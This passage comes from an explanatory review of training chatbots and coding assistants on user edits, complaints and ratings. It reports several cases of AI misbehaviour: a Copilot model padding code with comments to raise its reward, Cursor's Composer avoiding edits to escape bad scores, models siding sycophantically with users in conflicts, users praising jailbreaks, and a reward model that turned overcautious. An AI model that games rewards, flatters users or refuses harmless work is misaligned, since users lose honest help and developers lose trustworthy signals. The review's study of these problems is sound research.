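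The guarantee for preference learning doesn't depend on γ, but it requires the drafts and edits to cover the alternatives well. The chatbot learns little about kinds of reply that rarely appear in a pair. Learning from cost works best when the cost is easy to predict and the starting chatbot already gives good replies fairly often.

They then tested imitation and preference learning on simulated users. A language model played a user with hidden tastes, such as brevity or a question-and-answer format, which depended on the kind of article in the request. This simulated user edited drafts by Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model. A "strong" user fixed every fault at once, while a "weak" user fixed only some each time. After training on 20,000 summaries or 10,000 emails, each chatbot wrote 200 new texts for a strong user. The table gives the average number of word edits per word of the draft, so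 lower is better.

| Training | Summaries, strong editor | Summaries, weak editor | Emails, strong editor | Emails, weak editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses added | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between the trained chatbots | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

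On summaries, imitation helped when the editors were thorough but did almost nothing otherwise, as the theory predicts. On emails, DPO did equally well with either kind of editor. But on summaries with thorough editors, it made the chatbot worse than it was without training, which the theory does not explain. The models trained with DPO, alone or combined with imitation, tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, and the researchers trimmed the repetition before scoring. The last row comes from an algorithm that tries each trained chatbot on the live user and increasingly uses the one whose drafts need the fewest edits. This algorithm was always close to the best method but never the best itself.

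Misra and colleagues did not test using reinforcement learning to minimise how much users edit, because it is hard to implement. Their simulated users had fixed tastes and knew what they wanted, so the experiment shows little about edits that make a draft worse.

### Better is enough

The idea that a correction need not be the best answer is older than chatbots. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, had search engines, film recommendations and machine translation in mind. In each round the system offers an answer y and the user returns a somewhat better one, ȳ. If U measures how useful an answer is to the user and y* is the best possible answer, the feedback is "α-informative" when

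U(ȳ) − U(y) ≥ α [U(y*) − U(y)]

With α = 0.2, every correction closes at least a fifth of the gap between the system's answer and the best one, y*. Neither the user nor the system has to know α or y*.

Their algorithm assumes that usefulness is a weighted sum of the answer's features, with unknown weights. It starts with all weights at zero and offers the answer that scores highest on the current weights. After each correction, it adds the features of the user's version to the weights and subtracts those of its own. If the user's version was shorter and cited a source, the weights shift towards short answers with sources.

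After T rounds, the average gap between the answers offered and the best ones is at most

2R‖w*‖ / (α√T)

where R is the largest length a feature vector can have and ‖w*‖ is the length of the true weight vector. The proof is short. Each correction raises the overlap (the dot product) between the learned and the true weights by exactly the improvement the user made, so the overlap equals the sum of all improvements. The learned weights can't grow quickly, though. The system had already chosen the answer that scored highest on its current weights, so a correction never points the same way as those weights, and their length grows no faster than √T. An overlap can't exceed the product of the two lengths. The average improvement must therefore shrink, and since each improvement is at least a fraction α of the remaining gap, the gap shrinks too.

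A chatbot learns more slowly from small corrections. For an equally strong guarantee, users who close a fifth of the gap to the best answer have to make 25 times as many corrections as users who write the best answer. Mistaken corrections add another term to the bound, equal to the average size of the mistakes divided by α, where α is the fraction of the gap that users close. If users keep making mistakes at the same rate, this term doesn't shrink as they make more corrections.

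To check that ordinary behaviour can supply such corrections, Shivaswamy and Joachims used recordings of 16 students who each answered ten questions with Google. They moved every result a student had clicked to the top of the list, then used relevance judgements from five assessors to compare the new list with the original. The new list was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. The new list was still a good guide even when students had been shown Google's top ten in reverse order without knowing it.

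The bound doesn't carry over directly to chatbots, because a language model isn't a weighted sum of fixed features. The weaker assumption does carry over, and pairing an edit with the original draft relies on it too. But even that assumption can fail when users can't check the answer they are rewriting.

### Corrections, complaints and ratings at Meta

Meta compared these kinds of feedback on real chatbots in a project that contributed to BlenderBot 3. The first round of training data in Xu and colleagues' dataset, FITS (Feedback for Interactive Talk & Search), covers 38,523 chatbot messages. Crowdworkers were satisfied with 19,868 of them and wrote a better reply for 6,601. For the remaining 12,054, they corrected the search query or pointed to the search result the chatbot should have used.

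The researchers trained copies of BlenderBot 2, a chatbot of about 3 billion parameters, on different parts of this feedback. Crowdworkers then talked to each copy and judged its messages. Before training, they rated 33.2% of messages as good. Training on the written replies raised this to 40.3%, while the best method that used only the satisfied-or-not labels reached 37.8%. The labels helped more with SeeKeR, a better chatbot of similar size, which rose from 49.3% to 52.2% with written replies and to 55.5% with labels. This is possibly because SeeKeR could already write a good reply more often and mainly needed help choosing it. If so, a written reply helps most where the chatbot lacks the answer, as with the bus. Combining the labels with corrections to the search steps and the final reply worked best, reaching 47.0% for BlenderBot 2 and 59.1% for SeeKeR.

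Written corrections can also be used to train a different chatbot. Meta trained the 175-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3 partly on corrections to the replies of these much smaller models, and 64.8% of its messages were good, against 43.0% for a general language model of the same size that was given only a few examples. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the corrections, because BlenderBot 3 was also trained on other conversations.

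Crowdworkers write a better reply when the task requires it, but most users just complain or say nothing about the bad one. Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, therefore tried to turn complaints into corrections. They kept all the complaints in FITS, but kept the labels and written replies for only a fifth of the messages, which left 1,376 written replies. Their system, JUICER, first trains two helper models on this data. One, a satisfaction classifier, estimates whether a reply was good, and its accuracy rose from about 75% to 95% when it could read the user's next message. The other, a "reply corrector", reads the conversation, the bad reply and the complaint, and writes a better reply.

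The classifier then labels all the unlabelled replies. For each bad one, the corrector generates 60 candidate replies, and the classifier picks the one it scores highest. Some complaints, such as "You are talking nonsense!", are too vague to guide a correction. JUICER estimates how usable a complaint is by checking whether the chatbot's next message resembled it, a sign that the chatbot could act on it. About 62% of cases passed this check. The researchers then retrained BlenderBot 2 on the replies written by users, the replies labelled good and the new corrections.

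Training on the 1,376 written replies alone raised the share of good messages from 33.2% to 39.4%. JUICER raised it to 41.9%, and to 45.5% when the researchers also used the bad replies through a method called DIRECTOR. This is close to the 47.0% that Xu and colleagues achieved with all of the labels and corrections. DIRECTOR gives the chatbot a second output that estimates whether each possible next word belongs in a good reply. Users' ratings of whole conversations, out of five, fell from 3.09 to 2.89 with written replies alone and to 3.06 with JUICER. They rose, to 3.34, only when the bad replies were included.

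Shi and colleagues also trained a chatbot to reproduce users' complaints, and it got worse. Its word overlap with good replies written by people fell from 14.4 to 13.1 on a 100-point scale, while training on written replies raised it to 16.2. This is probably because a complaint is something the user would say, not the chatbot. In one of their examples, the conversation is about watermelons, and the chatbot says that it likes them too and then asks about the singer Harry Styles. The user objects, "That's a quick topic change!" A chatbot trained to produce this sentence at that point learns to object to changes of topic instead of staying on topic. JUICER avoids this problem by giving the complaint to the corrector as input.

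Complaints can still help as training targets. In the earlier study, Xu and colleagues marked the text to show the model that it was not an ordinary reply, and the share of good messages rose from 33.2% to 37.0%. They also had five times as much of this feedback, so the markers may not fully explain the increase.

Everyone in these experiments was a paid crowdworker. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) instead studied members of the American public who had talked to BlenderBot 3 on its website. They analysed about 227,000 conversations and classed a quarter of them as adversarial, meaning that a safety filter had flagged more than 5% of the messages in the conversation. Crowdworkers judged 83% of the chatbot's messages to be good, compared with 66% of the humans' messages overall and 45.5% in adversarial conversations.

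The self-feeding chatbot of 2019 learned by copying what satisfied partners said. Training a 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3 in the same way on the public's messages lowered the share of its replies that a reward model judged good from 82.9% to 79.0%. The researchers then set aside the public's written feedback and used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with the reasons users gave for them. They dropped users whose ratings disagreed too often with the predictions of a classifier trained on other ratings, and added judgements by crowdworkers. They used the resulting reward model to label the chatbot's past messages, then trained the chatbot to make the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely. This raised the share to 90.4%, and to 94.5% after a second round.

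These percentages somewhat overstate the method's benefit, since the same reward model chose the training examples and graded the results. Human judges confirmed the improvement in the full-size version, BlenderBot 3x, rating 94.4% of its replies as good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. Users' own text contributed to this gain only as context for the chatbot's replies.

### When the model rewrites its own answer

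Language models have since become good enough to do the reply corrector's job without special training. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a study from Meta, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort users' messages from WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5% of the messages, the user tried again with feedback, for example by refining the request or asking for more detail. Only 1.25% contained praise. After the fifth turn, 83% of the messages were new attempts with feedback.

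For each such message, Llama 3.1 8B used what the user had said to rewrite the earlier answer. The rewrite and the original became a pair for DPO, with the rewrite as the preferred answer. One filter removed pairs in which a reward model scored the rewrite lower than the original, and another removed pairs of poor quality. During training, the model was also given a short description of the user's tastes, which a language model had written from that user's earlier conversations.

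OpenAI's o3 model then simulated 100 users and compared each chatbot's answers with ChatGPT's original ones. Untrained Llama won 32.5% of the comparisons, and the trained version won 52.0%, or 54.9% when given a description of the user. In a study with ten people, participants preferred the trained version to the untrained one in 72.6% of cases.

The users' follow-up messages added about 6 points of the 19.5-point gain. Jin and colleagues estimated this by training another version on fresh answers that Llama wrote without seeing the original answer or the user's feedback. That version won 46.3%, which accounts for the other 14 points or so. The filters mattered more than the messages, because without them the whole gain shrank to 2.5 points. Many follow-ups were harmful, inconsistent with the original request or at odds with what most people want, so the researchers had to use the reward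 model to select which ones to train on.

The training data has another weakness. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, the researchers replaced its answers with Llama's but kept the users' messages, so a complaint about ChatGPT's answer may not fit the Llama answer that replaced it. An experiment on mathematics avoided this mismatch but used simulated users, who pointed out which step of a solution was wrong without correcting it. Training on 10,000 such cases raised average accuracy on four tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning from 26.5% to 31.8%. A user who can find a mistake but not fix it can therefore still teach the model something, if the model can fix it.

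*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* removes even the rewriting step. The model calculates how likely each token of its original answer was, first as it stood and then with the user's next message in view. If o is that message and yᵢ is a token, the training signal is

log π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) − log π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)

Training makes tokens less likely if they look worse in hindsight and more likely if they look better. When the user asked for YES or NO and received a sentence, the extra words should get negative values, whereas a thumbs-down would count against the whole reply.

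### Coding assistants and the edits programmers keep

Programmers correct a coding assistant as they work, by accepting, changing or deleting its code. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from 24 April 2026 the company would train models on interactions with the individual versions of its Copilot assistant, unless users opt out. The list of data quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft's GitHub is going to start using Copilot interactions to train AI* (2026) includes "Outputs accepted or modified by you". The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* reports that, in tests, using data from Microsoft's employees had already raised the share of suggestions that programmers accept.

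The code editor Cursor has described its training in more detail. Its Tab model suggests the next change as a programmer types, and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified version: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

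0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so training favours suggestions with more than a one-in-four chance. The reward applies to suggestions from the current model, so Cursor has to release a new version and collect fresh reactions for every training step, which takes one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplied together, these figures mean that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The benefit was that programmers had fewer unwanted suggestions to ignore.

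Acceptance is only a rating, and GitHub's *The road to better completions* acknowledges that concentrating on it can favour many short and simple completions. The company now also counts the characters that programmers accept and then keep. This comes close to measuring how much they edit a suggestion, because code they delete or rewrite no longer counts. A later model raised the number of characters kept by 20%. But an early version trained with reinforcement learning made its completions longer by padding the code with comments, until GitHub penalised them.

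Cursor also trains Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks, on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that in an A/B test the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made and didn't measure the work it left undone, so the model could avoid a bad score by not editing. Composer began to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, and Cursor had to change the reward to stop the number of edits from falling sharply.

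GitHub first used imitation to train a different feature, which predicts a programmer's next edit. A model trained on finished code changes was too cautious and often did nothing, because the finished version doesn't show the steps that led to it. Training on recordings of volunteers at work gave much better results, and a small, carefully selected set worked better than a larger one. But imitation could not teach the model what makes a suggestion bad, so GitHub added reinforcement learning, with rewards from a large language model that applied written criteria. It used users' acceptances to compare versions before release.

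### Whose corrections count

Few people write replies for the chatbots they use. Even the FITS crowdworkers, who were paid and had to give feedback after every message, wrote a better reply for only 17% of messages. When the public used BlenderBot 3, people gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 5% of its messages, though doing so takes only a click. Xu and colleagues warned in 2022 that asking for detailed feedback could put people off using a chatbot.

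Users who do write replies may be wrong, like the man who wanted to hear that he could stop his blood pressure tablets. If he rewrites the advice that way, a chatbot trained by imitation learns to give his version, one trained on preferences learns that his version is better than the original, and one trained to reduce edit cost learns that the original was a poor draft.

A correction can also be right for one person and wrong for the next. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 people the same long answer, and 90 leave it alone while 10 cut it to half its length. An imitator that also trains on the unedited answers will learn to give the short version a tenth of the time. DPO learns nothing from the 90, because an unedited answer makes a pair of two identical texts and the terms in the loss cancel out. The ten remaining pairs all favour the short version, so the loss keeps falling as the preference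 for short answers grows. Unless the developer stops training early, ten people's taste would then set the length for everybody. The edit cost reflects the majority's preference better. The long answer averages 0.05 edits per word, and the short one would average 0.9 if the other 90 people restored the missing half. But the developer can measure that second figure only by showing people short answers.

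Users' tastes differ. Jin and colleagues found that, among 5,000 WildChat users, 50% preferred full answers and 36% concise ones, while 60% wanted expert knowledge and 24% wanted something a beginner could follow. Some programmers told GitHub that its edit suggestions were too eager, while others wanted them sooner and more often. Drawing the corrections from more people helps, since training on 1,268 users gave better results than training on the same amount of data from ten.

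The other remedy is to tell the model whose correction it is learning from, as Jin and colleagues did with descriptions of users. When the trained model could read such a description before answering, it won 62.5% of comparisons on fit with the user's tastes, up from 54.6%. Its win rate on following the user's actual request fell slightly, from 45.5% to 44.5%.

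## How well do ratings track accuracy, safety and the user's own interests?

Developers collect ratings on a small share of a chatbot's replies and from a small share of its users. For example, the public rated about 5% of BlenderBot 3's messages.

### Who rates

Missing ratings would do little harm if raters were a random sample of users. But people choose whether to rate, and enthusiasts may do so more often. This can reverse the ranking of two versions of a chatbot. Suppose 10,000 people try version A and another 10,000 try version B. In each group, 8,000 are occasional users, of whom 1% rate the reply, and 2,000 are enthusiasts, of whom 20% do.

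| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Occasional users who like the reply | 80% | 60% |
| Enthusiasts who like the reply | 50% | 90% |
| All users who like the reply | 74% | 66% |
| Thumbs-up among the ratings | 264 of 480 (55%) | 408 of 480 (85%) |

More users like A, but B wins by 30 points because enthusiasts supply 400 of the 480 ratings.

A developer who knows how often each group rates can correct for this by dividing each rating by its group's rate. An occasional user's rating then counts 100 times and an enthusiast's 5 times. For A this gives (64 × 100 + 200 × 5) / 10,000 = 74%, and for B it gives 66%, which are the true figures. The corrected figures are less precise because most of the weight now rests on 80 ratings per version. A's 8-point lead has a standard error of almost 6 points. B's uncorrected 30-point lead has a standard error of less than 3 points, so it looks far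 more certain even though it is wrong.

Weighting by group doesn't help if satisfaction affects who rates. Suppose all users are alike, and A pleases 74% of them while B pleases 66%. Dissatisfied users rate either one 6% of the time. Satisfied users rate A 2% of the time but B 4%, perhaps because B ends with a friendly line that people want to answer. With 10,000 users each, A gets 148 thumbs-up and 156 thumbs-down, or 49% positive, and B gets 264 and 204, or 56%. The developer can't correct this by weighting because it can't see how satisfied the silent users were.

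Economists often use the Heckman selection model for this problem. It jointly estimates whether a person responds and what their response is. It works best when something affects whether people respond but not what they say, such as a rating button that the developer makes more prominent for randomly chosen users. Researchers who analysed donated chat histories in 2026 used this model after finding that younger and single people were more likely to donate. The weighting by Jung and colleagues, described earlier, corrects for which questions people rate but not for who rates them.

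Another approach is to read what users write next, so that nobody has to press a button. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) did this with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. It also found that reward models trained on equal amounts of data were consistently better when the data came from ten times as many users. Drawing on more users limits the influence of a few heavy users, but everyone in WildChat had agreed to share their conversations in return for free access, so they are a selected group too.

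Most users don't say in their follow-up messages whether the chatbot's answer was good. Peng and colleagues used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to classify 10,000 of these messages, and it labelled 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. Studies by Jin and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues found more feedback, probably because they defined it more broadly. Praise was rare in all three studies, so a developer who relies on messages learns mostly what users dislike.

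### Whether other people agree

Meta checked the public's ratings of the 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3 by showing some of the rated messages to crowdworkers, who agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes.

These figures make dislikes look more reliable than likes, but that may be because of how Meta counted. Three crowdworkers judged each message, and Meta recorded a dislike if any of them disliked it. If they judged independently, each liked about 89% of the messages that users had liked (0.89³ is about 0.70), but disliked only about 41% of those that users had disliked (1 − 0.59³ is about 0.79). In practice they would often object to the same messages, so the true rates are probably below 89% and above 41%. A single crowdworker may still have agreed with likes more often than with dislikes.

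Users and crowdworkers also differed on what was wrong with bad messages. Users who disliked a message cited nonsense or errors almost as often as they cited the chatbot ignoring them or going off topic. Crowdworkers attributed 73% of bad messages to going off topic and 27% to nonsense or errors.

Disagreement between users and outside readers doesn't show who was right. Meta suspected that hostile users explained part of it, but a user may also have wanted something that a stranger reading the conversation couldn't guess. Researchers need questions with known answers to find out whether ratings track accuracy.

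### Whether complaints reveal wrong answers

Peng and colleagues provide the best evidence that they do. They sorted users' follow-up messages into five levels: explicit rejection, correction of an error, neutral, positive engagement (such as a relevant follow-up question) and explicit satisfaction. They dropped the neutral ones, which left about 186,000 replies with a label from 1 to 4, and trained a reward model to estimate the chance that a reply's label y is above each level. The reward is the expected label:

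R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

If those chances are 90%, 60% and 10%, the reward is 2.6.

They tested the result, WildReward, against eight reward models that other developers had trained, mostly on pairs of replies. One test, the hard part of RM-Bench, checks whether a reward model picks the correct answer when length and style favour the wrong one. The larger WildReward model, with 8 billion parameters, was right 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best other model. It also came first on a test of choosing correct answers from several candidates, by 65.6% to 64.4%. It was worse than the best other model at predicting which reply people prefer, scoring 62.5% against 64.6%. Complaints from real users therefore seem to contain information about correctness that ordinary comparisons partly miss, perhaps because someone who tries to use a wrong answer discovers the error.

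Part of the advantage may have other causes. WildReward started from Qwen3, a newer language model than those behind most competing models, and gpt-oss-120b's own assessment of a reply may have affected how it interpreted the user's message. Counting follow-up questions as approval is also risky, because people ask them when the first answer was incomplete too.

Liu and colleagues benefited much less from similar conversations. They trained two small language models, Vicuna and Mistral, using conversations from WildChat and from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which comes from a website where people compare anonymous chatbots. One method, KTO, used praised replies as good examples and criticised replies as bad ones. The other two were supervised fine-tuning on answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote, either from the request alone or from the request and the user's complaint. The table shows the results for WildChat.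 MT-Bench consists of 80 short two-part questions, and WildBench consists of longer, more complicated requests from real users. GPT-4 graded the answers to both.

| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
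| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New answers that use the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

KTO helped Mistral but made Vicuna slightly worse on the harder test. Training on answers that took the complaint into account gave the best results on short questions. On WildBench, however, it worked less well than training on answers written without the complaint, and Vicuna scored lower than it had before training. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows the requests less closely.

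The complaint did little to improve even GPT-4o-mini's own answers. On LMSYS, a reward model given the complaint scored the answer written with it above the one written without it in only 48% of cases, and in 19% when given only the original request.

The two projects differ in ways that could explain the contrast. Liu and colleagues' detector often mistook ordinary messages for feedback, while Peng and colleagues treated a message as neutral unless the evidence was strong, and discarded neutral messages. Peng and colleagues also had about nine times as many examples, and they used complaints to grade the replies that had provoked them, which requires less information from a complaint than using it to guide a better answer.

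### Complaints about proper refusals

Chatbots should not learn from some accurate complaints, because the user wanted something the chatbot should not provide. To see what kind of request draws praise, Liu and colleagues scored 6,000 user messages with Perspective, an automatic tool that rates how toxic a text is. On both sites, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, which fits the earlier evidence that users praise chatbots for complying when they should not.

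Users' reasons for praising the chatbot also differed between sites. In WildChat, the requests that drew praise were on average the best written, which suggests that users were thanking the chatbot for handling a demanding task well. In LMSYS, they were the worst written, and many were attempts to get the chatbot to break its safety rules, known as jailbreaking. These users praised the chatbot to encourage it to go further. Training on praise from both sites would therefore reward a chatbot for breaking its safety rules as well as for doing good work.

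Refusals didn't explain most of the complaints. They made up about 2.5% of replies in LMSYS and less than 1% in WildChat, and were no more common before a complaint than elsewhere. A developer might reasonably decide to ignore the problem based on these figures.

WildReward shows why that would be a mistake. Peng and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b judge, for each strong complaint, whether the chatbot had been right to refuse. This corrected only about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the data. They then trained the smaller, 4-billion-parameter version with and without this check and tested both on pairs of one refusal and one answer.

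| Share of correct choices | With the check | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests, where refusing is right | 90.4% | 28.5% |
| Harmless requests, where answering is right | 72.0% | 97.0% |
| Ordinary chat | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| Mathematics | 75.6% | 74.6% |
| Code | 65.8% | 64.8% |

Without the check, the reward model scored answering above refusing for almost every request, including most of the dangerous ones. A developer who tested it only on chat, mathematics and code would have missed this. So few labels could have such a large effect because refusals are rare, so the model had little other data from which to learn when to refuse.

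The check also made the reward model wrongly prefer a refusal for 28% of harmless requests, up from 3%, and a chatbot trained on that reward could become overcautious. It replaces the user's verdict with another model's assessment of what counts as a proper refusal. Because it covers only refusals, and the man with the blood pressure tablets got a proper answer, his complaint would stay in the data.

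### Helpers and trolls

Some users give wrong feedback on purpose. In a sample of BlenderBot 3 conversations, crowdworkers judged about one in eight of the public's messages to be rude or inappropriate. Users who sent one unsafe message were more likely than others to send another.

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested whether a developer can use such habits to filter feedback. They trained a classifier to recognise unsafe messages, using labels from simulated users who each labelled about ten messages. "Helpers" labelled everything correctly, and "trolls" gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

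To find suspicious labels, the researchers split the data into parts and predicted the labels in each part with a classifier trained on the other parts. They could then remove the labels that disagreed with the prediction, remove every label from users whose labels disagreed too often, or do both. The table gives the error rate on correctly labelled messages, with safe and unsafe messages weighted equally.

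| Filter | Helpers only | Half trolls | Half "gaslight" trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Suspicious labels removed | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Suspicious users removed | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Both removed | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| All troll labels removed by an oracle | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Removing both suspect users and suspect individual labels worked best against ordinary trolls and did almost no harm when there weren't any. Removing a user discards the correct labels that a part-time troll supplies, while removing only single labels misses wrong ones that look plausible. Ju and colleagues also tried a softer version that averages the trust in a label with the trust in the same user's other labels. Suppose the classifier gives a label a 60% chance of being right. With equal weights, the label scores 0.75 if the user's other labels average 0.9, and 0.4 if they average 0.2, so a developer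 could keep it in the first case and drop it in the second.

All three filters in the table made the classifier worse than using no filter when the trolls were "gaslight" trolls, who send only unsafe messages that are hard to recognise as unsafe and mark them all as safe. Removing suspicious users raised the error to 38%, even though every label removed came from a troll.

Ju and colleagues also applied the methods to 527 messages that the public had sent to BlenderBot 3, using crowdworkers' judgements as the standard, and again found that looking at a user's whole record helped. But such a filter measures disagreement with a prediction, and honest users can disagree too. If most users praise a popular misconception, the filter may discard an expert's low rating. Research has shown that hostile ratings can alter a model for everyone who uses it, so developers have good reason to filter. However,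 they need some correct answers from another source to check what the filter removes.

### Agreeable and challenging chatbots

Even an honest, careful user can prefer a reply that serves him badly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested this with advice about personal conflicts. They first measured how often 11 language models endorse what a user did. On general requests for advice, the models did so 48% more often than people who answered the same requests. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's community had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

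Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then compared replies that agreed with participants and replies that disagreed. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7. Willingness to repair the relationship combined three questions, about apologising, doing something to make things better and changing their own behaviour. The table shows how many points the agreeable version raised or lowered scores compared with the disagreeing one, with 95% confidence intervals for the live chat.

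| Measure | First imagined conflict study (804 people) | Second imagined conflict study (801 people) | Live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

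In the live chat, the agreeable chatbot made people about half a point less willing to repair the relationship, but they rated its quality about half a point higher. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disagreeing reply, compared with 50% after an agreeable one. A reward based on the quality ratings would therefore favour the chatbot that discouraged apologies.

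Participants didn't seem to notice that the agreeable chatbot was biased in their favour. They called the chatbot objective, fair or honest about equally often in both conditions. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the replies and others that an AI had. The first group rated the replies higher for quality and trust, but the replies changed both groups' views of the conflict equally.

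One weakness of the comparison is that neither chatbot was neutral. According to the study's preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one chatbot in the live chat was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The effects are the difference between these two extremes, and part of that difference may come from the second chatbot making people feel guilty. The researchers considered neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval.

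Nobody knows who was in the wrong in the live chats, because the researchers asked for ambiguous conflicts, such as leaving someone out or interfering in someone else's business, and had only the participant's account. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, in which case the agreeable chatbot gave them the better advice. The experiments also measured intentions after a single conversation, not whether participants made up with the other person or came back to the chatbot.

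Hall and Hart (2026) tested a popular chatbot without special instructions, a comparison that Cheng and colleagues lacked. According to Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean article about the experiment, 438 participants each chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or the ordinary one. People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed talking to it more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

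Lee reports the direction of these differences but not their size, so they can't be compared with the effects in the table. Longer messages are a sign of effort, but a challenged user may also write more because he has to defend himself. People who feel they have learned more have not necessarily made a better decision. Still, the experiment shows that even users' own reports can conflict. A developer would pick the validating chatbot after asking "Did you enjoy this?" but the challenging one after asking "Did you learn anything?" Paid annotators, like unpaid users, sometimes prefer flattering answers.

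Chatbot advice can have large consequences. Lee cites a South Korean government survey of 1,019 people who had recently used generative AI. Of these, 44% had used it for mental health or counselling, and 18% of that group said they had made a major decision on its advice, such as leaving a job or a partner. A thumbs-up given during the conversation cannot reflect how the decision turned out, because the user gives it before the outcome is known.

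### When warmth is what the user needs

Users can reasonably like a warm reply. People often talk about a conflict or a bad day because they want comfort, and a user who feels better afterwards has got what they wanted. A mental health expert quoted in TechRadar's *I find it sycophantic but it gives me dopamine hits* says validation can help people accept what they have been through and acknowledge their pain, but becomes dangerous when it encourages harmful behaviour.

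In *Can Chatbots Ever Provide More Social Connection Than Humans?*, Folk, Yu and Dunn had 801 people share good news with a partner who responded more or less supportively. How participants felt afterwards depended on how supportive the partner was, not on whether they believed it was a chatbot or a human. A chatbot that challenged someone sharing good news would be less pleasant to talk to, and its response would be no wiser.

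Warmth can also be separated from agreement. In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues wrote each reply in a neutral style and in the style of a close friend. The friendly style had no significant effect on whether participants thought they were right or wanted to repair the relationship, but whether the reply approved of their behaviour did. A chatbot can therefore be kind to a user while telling him that he owes someone an apology. However, a developer can't tell from a thumbs-up whether the user liked the warmth or the agreement.

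Users also have some right to judge for themselves. Only the user knows whether an explanation made sense to him, a message sounded like him, or a conversation made him feel less alone. Cheng and colleagues used the majority view on a Reddit forum to decide who was in the wrong, and they acknowledge that this view may reflect the norms of a particular population. A developer that overrides users' ratings has to substitute someone else's values, and may end up lecturing people who understand their own lives better than it does.

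This argument is strongest for what a user can notice at the time. It is weaker when the reply affects someone outside the conversation, such as the other person in a quarrel, or when the benefit has to last. beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reproduces the abstract of an experiment by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues with 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, the students talked to a supportive chatbot, texted another student or kept a short journal. Earlier work had found that brief chats with a chatbot help straight away, and this experiment tested whether daily use reduces loneliness over time. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that texting another student reduced loneliness and worked better than the chatbot. A student could therefore have honestly rated every chatbot conversation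 highly and still have been better off texting a stranger.

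## What happened when Meta trained its assistant on heart reactions?

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart. In 2025, Han and colleagues at Meta reported that they had trained the assistant with a reward for replies likely to receive a heart. To isolate the reward's effect, they trained three versions that differed only in the weight on this reward and gave them to randomly chosen users.

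### Why Meta chose hearts

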